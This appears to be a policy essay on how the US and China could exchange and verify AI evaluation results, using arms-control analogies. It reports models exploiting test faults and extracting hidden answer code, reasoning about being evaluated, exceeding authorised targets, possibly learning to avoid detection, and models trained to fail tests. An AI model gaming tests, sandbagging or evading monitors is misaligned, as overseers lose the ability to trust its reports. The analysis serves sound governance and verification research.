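Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that AI talks with China give Washington "visibility into where China is going". She added that without them Washington would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument was meant to persuade Americans, but a Chinese official could cite the same words as a reason to say little, which is the problem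 Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control.

The risk depends on what the evaluation tests. A rival gains very little from learning that a model invents legal citations. But if it learns that the model can break into a certain kind of industrial control system, it knows what is now possible, and perhaps which of its own systems to repair or which of the other side's to attack.

Letting a rival test a model would give away even more. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, and said that the Chinese government had probably known. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless. Evaluation, like distillation, requires putting many questions to a model and keeping the answers, so American developers have reason to refuse a Chinese tester whatever the test is for.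 Beijing, for its part, has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and can be used for hacking, according to Anews. Such controls could make it harder for foreigners to test the models that worry them most.

The two countries also have different access to each other's models. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so American officials can download and test those models without asking. CAISSI, under an earlier name, did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025 and judged them weaker and less secure than American ones. Most leading American models run only on their owners' computers. China would therefore learn more than the United States from an exchange about released models, as the United States would have learned more than the Soviet Union from an exchange of missile totals in 1969.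 Both countries could learn something new from an exchange about unreleased models, but they would also have more to hide.

### Steps that need less agreement

Some proposed measures do not depend on limits or balance. In *AI and International Stability*, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) warn that armed forces may rush unreliable AI into service or misread what an autonomous weapon has done. They propose an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent collisions and provocations between the two navies. They also suggest that governments explain how they test military AI, which could show that a system had been tested carefully without revealing how well it fights.

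*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker et al., 2023) extends the idea to the large general-purpose models that companies build. Its proposals came out of a workshop that OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, organised. They include hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models and their limits, labels that show where content came from, joint exercises to find weaknesses, and shared evaluations. Companies could carry out several of these without a treaty, and the OpenAI–Anthropic tests of 2025 were a small example. But the companies' participation would not bind their governments, and a Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether an American company's report had left out something its government wanted to keep secret.

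More recent research tries to separate safer subjects for cooperation from riskier ones. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. It concludes that research on verifying claims about AI, and on shared protocols, may be suitable. *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents and finds overlapping concerns about reliability and transparency. Similar language is weak evidence that the two governments will cooperate, but it identifies subjects on which they could begin without first agreeing on what the problem is.

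The incident channel needs the least political agreement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires both countries to acknowledge that they are vulnerable, but does not require strategic trust. He suggested named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that such a channel was easily achievable but doubted that the two governments would use it well or that it would reduce their competition. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A new channel will not help if officials do not answer it, and even an honest explanation may not persuade a government that already suspects an attack.

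The United States and China can each remove one obstacle without the other's consent. Lee and Hedlin want the United States to require testing of its most advanced models and to require outside auditors to report. They want China to bring together the agencies that can give orders to companies and the people who know how to test models. Either government could then report incidents, and later test results, that it had some way to confirm for itself.

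## Designing an exchange of AI evaluation results

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, scored both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 test. The test puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out the rules and wins. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the scores came from different harnesses, meaning the software, tools and settings through which a tester runs a model.

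ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports both scores. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and the model selects which notes to carry forward as it plays. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. The lower, Standard score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the higher score better indicates what Astra can do for a customer who runs it as OpenAI intended.

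A government that received one score without the name of the harness could badly misjudge a rival's progress. Journalists did so that month when they compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored on a different harness, the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, the gain was 55 points rather than 92.

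A model's settings can change its score even when the harness stays the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 per cent with its reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it acts) set to low and 62.7 per cent with it set to the maximum. A developer that wanted to hide Astra's ability could have reported the lower score without falsifying anything.

### Writing a counting rule for scores

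A counting rule for AI would have to specify the exact version of the model and whether its safeguards were on, because a model that refuses dangerous questions will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. It would also have to set the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts at each task and how much the tester may spend.

An exchange also needs a rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheats. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes in half its attempts. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures,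 which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and even the lowest had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

A new version of a test can change an old model's score. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and revised some existing ones. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. A rival unaware of the changes might have thought that GPT-5 had improved by 55 per cent, just as the START figures could have suggested that a Trident submarine had lost half its warheads. METR avoided this by publishing old and new estimates side by side for several models. Governments that changed a shared test would need to do the same.

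The parties would also have to choose between two kinds of score. A score on a standard harness resembles New START's count of the warheads actually on a missile, because it describes performance under agreed conditions. The best score anyone has obtained under any settings is closer to START I's rule, which counted a new type of missile as carrying the most warheads its owner had tested on it. A planner preparing for the worst case needs the best score, which can be much higher than the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold rise for GPT-5.6 Sol without any change to the model. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labeled results from both of its harnesses, and governments could likewise exchange both scores.

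James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, doubts that arms control is the right framework for AI at this stage. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he cites the two countries' different views of the risks and the lack of data for such negotiations, and suggests working on standards and guidelines instead. A counting rule is a standard, so the two governments could start by agreeing on one and decide later whether to exchange any scores. Without one, they might repeat the MBFR talks, in which two alliances argued for years over totals without establishing what each had counted.

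### How quickly a score goes out of date

Figures for nuclear forces change slowly. Russia's deployed warheads increased by 41, or only about 3 per cent, between September 2018 and March 2019, so the September figure was still nearly right when the March one arrived.

AI figures change much faster. In METR's January table, the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Six months is just over two doublings, so a declared figure would be too low by a factor of about four by the time the next one was due. METR's estimate for the longer period since 2023 was 131 days, a little over four months. With a doubling time of four months, the factor would be about 2.8.

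Forecasts cannot reliably fill the gap. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that her forecasts for software engineering looked "much too conservative" a month after she made them.

More frequent exchanges would not solve the problem, because most of the change from one week's figure to the next would be noise. If time horizons double every 89 days, rivals would have to exchange figures about every four days to keep the last reported time horizon within 3 per cent of the current one. The tests are far too imprecise for that. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 320 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

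A developer's best score stays the same until the developer finishes a new model or finds a better way to run an old one, and then it jumps. METR's trend is a line through models that came out weeks or months apart. A state should therefore send a notice when the score jumps, as a CFE party did when a unit's holdings changed by 10 per cent.

The events that call for a notice should include a developer's first internal use of a more capable model, which may come well before its release. So should a new harness that substantially raises an old model's score, the theft or publication of a model's weights, and a serious incident. Each government would first need its companies to report these events to it. Lee and Hedlin write that the Trump administration's "Super Intelligence Force" is designing ways for the government to receive reports of AI incidents, but that other bodies would have to make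 its recommendations enforceable.

A scheduled exchange would still be useful. If states sent only event notices, six months of silence could mean that nothing had happened or that a government was hiding something. If they also had to send a complete list twice a year, a government that had withheld a notice would have to leave the event out of the written list too.

Immediate notices reveal a breakthrough to a rival when that knowledge is most valuable, so the parties could allow a delay for capability results. At the 89-day doubling rate, a 30-day delay would make a figure too low by a factor of about 1.3, which is much better than a factor of four. They should not allow a delay for incidents, because an explanation of an apparent attack is of little use a month later.

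### Confirming what a model can do

A satellite can photograph the building that houses a model, but the photograph doesn't show what the model can do. The recipient of a test result has to repeat the test or find some other reason to believe the result.

The simplest method is to let a third party run the test. For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the final version, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. This was more than an outsider usually sees, but METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. A Chinese official would have even more reason for caution. Rival states would need a tester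 that both sides trusted and neither could silence, and the UN inspections in Iraq show how hard it is to keep such a body neutral.

Secure hardware could reduce the need for trust. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running tests in a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer loads the model's weights, the tester loads the questions, and neither can see what the other loaded. The hardware then runs the test, digitally signs the result and publishes it.

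A tester could still use the questions to extract secrets about the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), suggests letting very little information leave the secure hardware, such as only "pass" or "fail". The developer could also ask to see the questions first, but that would make it easier to prepare the model to pass. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic.

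The hardware is not yet ready for use between rivals. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat current versions, and a government may distrust a chip designed by the other side's companies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate device to address the second problem. It would record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips so that both sides could check the record later, but the design is only schematic.

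Human inspectors could start work before technical checks are ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often replace technical checks that do not yet work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that inspections are feasible now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspections would also raise the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because an inspector checking a data centre's compliance could also learn about its hardware and security.

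### Confirming that it can do no more

All these methods are better at confirming a high score than a low one. If a model solves a hard problem without having seen the answer, it has the ability to solve it. If it fails, the problem may be too hard, the harness may be poor, or someone may have trained the model to fail.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested and might then give worse answers or behave better, whereas a missile's warhead count does not change in response to an inspection. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. At the event China Daily covered, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the two countries could exchange methods for testing such systems.

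A government could also submit an honest score for one model and hide a stronger one. Monitoring computing hardware could help here, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and usually several months. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier must confirm that developers trained and ran their declared models as they said, that those models have the declared properties, that declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres are missing from the list.

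A regime can do three of these jobs well and still fail at the fourth. Suppose the checks would catch 90 per cent of false training records, 80 per cent of false test results and 70 per cent of undeclared work at known sites, but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres. A state that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data centre and face a 20 per cent risk of being caught.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that hidden sites would be the first part of such a regime to become unmanageable as dangerous models come to need less hardware. New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent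 of the total. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 powerful chips, but may miss smaller ones. One per cent of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch could not trace to a company would fill four or five sites of that size.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that violators would want access to monitored data centres as well as small hidden sites, because the monitored centres hold most of the computing power. Hardware monitoring could therefore make it harder to hide a new leading model, even if it missed some secret work.

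But hardware monitoring could not reveal a secret test of a declared model, because the test would use too little computing power for anyone to notice. ARC Prize's run of Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness cost about $26,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect work by thousands of chips over several months. A developer could therefore repeat the ARC test with better settings and keep the result secret.

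### What each level of detail gives away

A government could report its models' abilities in four ways, each more detailed than the last:

| What the government shares | What a rival learns about the danger | What a rival learns about catching up |
|---|---|---|
| That a model crossed an agreed threshold | A specified danger now exists | The ability is achievable |
| The band that a score falls in | Roughly how serious the danger is | The approximate size of the gap |
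| The exact score and test settings | Enough to compare with its own models and watch for small changes | The size of the gap, and which settings work well |
| The test itself | How to look for the same danger in its own models | A target to train towards, and perhaps better ways to run its models |

The test gives a rival the most practical help in both respects. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers can improve their products with the same techniques that testers use to draw the best performance from a model. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers and is now part of the standing instructions for some models. Developers who want a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a test with a numerical score to measure their progress. A government could share the general method and withhold the questions and the techniques.

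Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, makes similar distinctions for friendly governments. She would share evaluation standards and definitions of an incident by default, and decide case by case on detailed methods and on results for released models. She would share results for unreleased models only with the most trusted partners, partly because companies might stop cooperating if their secrets leaked. Rivals would probably want to share less, but a warning about a new model is most useful before its release.

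A threshold report could reconcile these aims because it reveals little. It may also be more reliable than a score. METR could not say whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or 270, but it still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based that conclusion partly on other test results that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend in AI, so a rival would have to trust METR's judgement as well as its measurements.

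A large drawback of threshold reports is that a government learns nothing while its rival approaches the threshold, then receives alarming news all at once. Reporting in bands gives earlier warning. Suppose the bands for time horizons run from 1 to 4 hours, 4 to 16 and 16 to 64. At the 89-day doubling time, a developer that kept pace with the trend would move up one band about every six months. Two countries in the same band could still be almost six months apart, so neither would learn that the race was close, knowledge that is dangerous in some race models.

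Narrower bands would give a false impression of precision. METR's confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol already covers parts of two of these wide bands. The declaring party should say when a result might belong in the next band up.

Safety results are better candidates for exact figures because they reveal less about how to build a more capable model. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases in a new test, while Astra did so in 0 per cent. A rival would need to know the number of cases, because with 100 cases, a model that misbehaved 3 per cent of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of a perfect score. A rival would also want an independent version of the test, since OpenAI built this one.

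Even a perfect score from an independent tester could be misleading. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR could not settle whether this had happened by testing a model before release, because settling it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The Straits Times reported Kyle Chan's doubts about an AI arms treaty. Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. The two governments could add bands and thresholds later, once each had seen how the other used the information it received.

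### A declaration for an invented model

The following declaration is an illustration. The model, the figures and the form are all invented.

| Entry | What the government declares | How the recipient could check |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Heron 3, with an identifier computed from its weights | Secure hardware computes the identifier again before each test |
| **Use** | Internal use since 12 January 2027; no public release | Interviews with staff; intelligence |
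| **Test** | Agreed software tasks, version 4; a neutral tester holds the questions | The tester confirms the version |
| **Settings** | Standard harness, maximum reasoning effort, safeguards off, $200 per task | The tester repeats the run |
| **Result** | Time horizon between 4 and 16 hours | The tester repeats the run |
| **Cheating** | 6 per cent of attempts, scored as failures; the band would be 16 to 64 hours if they were successes | The tester reads a sample of the attempts |
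| **Best result under any other settings** | Between 4 and 16 hours | No direct check |
| **Safety** | Exceeded its authorised target in 3 of 500 cases | The tester runs its own version |
| **Training hardware** | 30,000 chips at two declared sites | Satellites, power records and inspections |

The identifier serves the same purpose as the number on a New START missile. If anyone changes the weights, the identifier changes too, so the secure hardware would detect the switch if the government submitted a weaker model under Heron 3's name. But before calculating the identifier, the developer could still train Heron 3 itself to fail the test.

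Now suppose that Heron 3's developer finds a better way for it to keep notes during long tasks. The model is the same, but it can do more, so the government sends this equally fictional notice:

| Entry | Event notice |
|---|---|
| **Reference** | Notice 27-0031, which updates declaration 27-0004 |
| **Model** | Heron 3, same identifier |
| **Event** | A new harness raised the model's score on 3 March 2027 |
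| **Change** | From the 4–16 hour band to the 16–64 hour band |
| **Safety** | Not yet tested with the new harness; results due by 17 March |
| **Current use** | 40 staff only, until the safety test is complete |
| **Date sent** | 5 March 2027, within the five days allowed |

The reference number works like those on New START notifications. The recipient learns from the safety entry that the January figure of 3 cases in 500 may no longer apply, because Heron 3 may behave differently now that it can work for longer.

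The hardest entry in the declaration to verify is the best result under any other settings. A neutral tester can confirm that Heron 3 reaches the declared band on the Standard harness, but not that nobody has obtained a better result with different settings. A secret test needs few people and little hardware, so whistleblowers and power meters are unlikely to expose it. A dishonest government would therefore choose to falsify this entry.

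The March notice would not show whether the developer discovered the new harness on 3 March or had already used it in January without disclosing it. About five weeks after METR reported on the finished GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI announced that two settings had tripled the model's ARC-AGI-3 score. A late improvement therefore does not prove that a developer has hidden anything.

The parties could reduce the problem by giving the neutral tester two weeks with each declared model and letting it try any harness. If the tester reached the 16–64 hour band in January, that result would replace the developer's figure, whether the developer had lied or had not found the better method. A skilled developer might still know a technique the tester missed, so the recipient should treat the tester's best result as a minimum.
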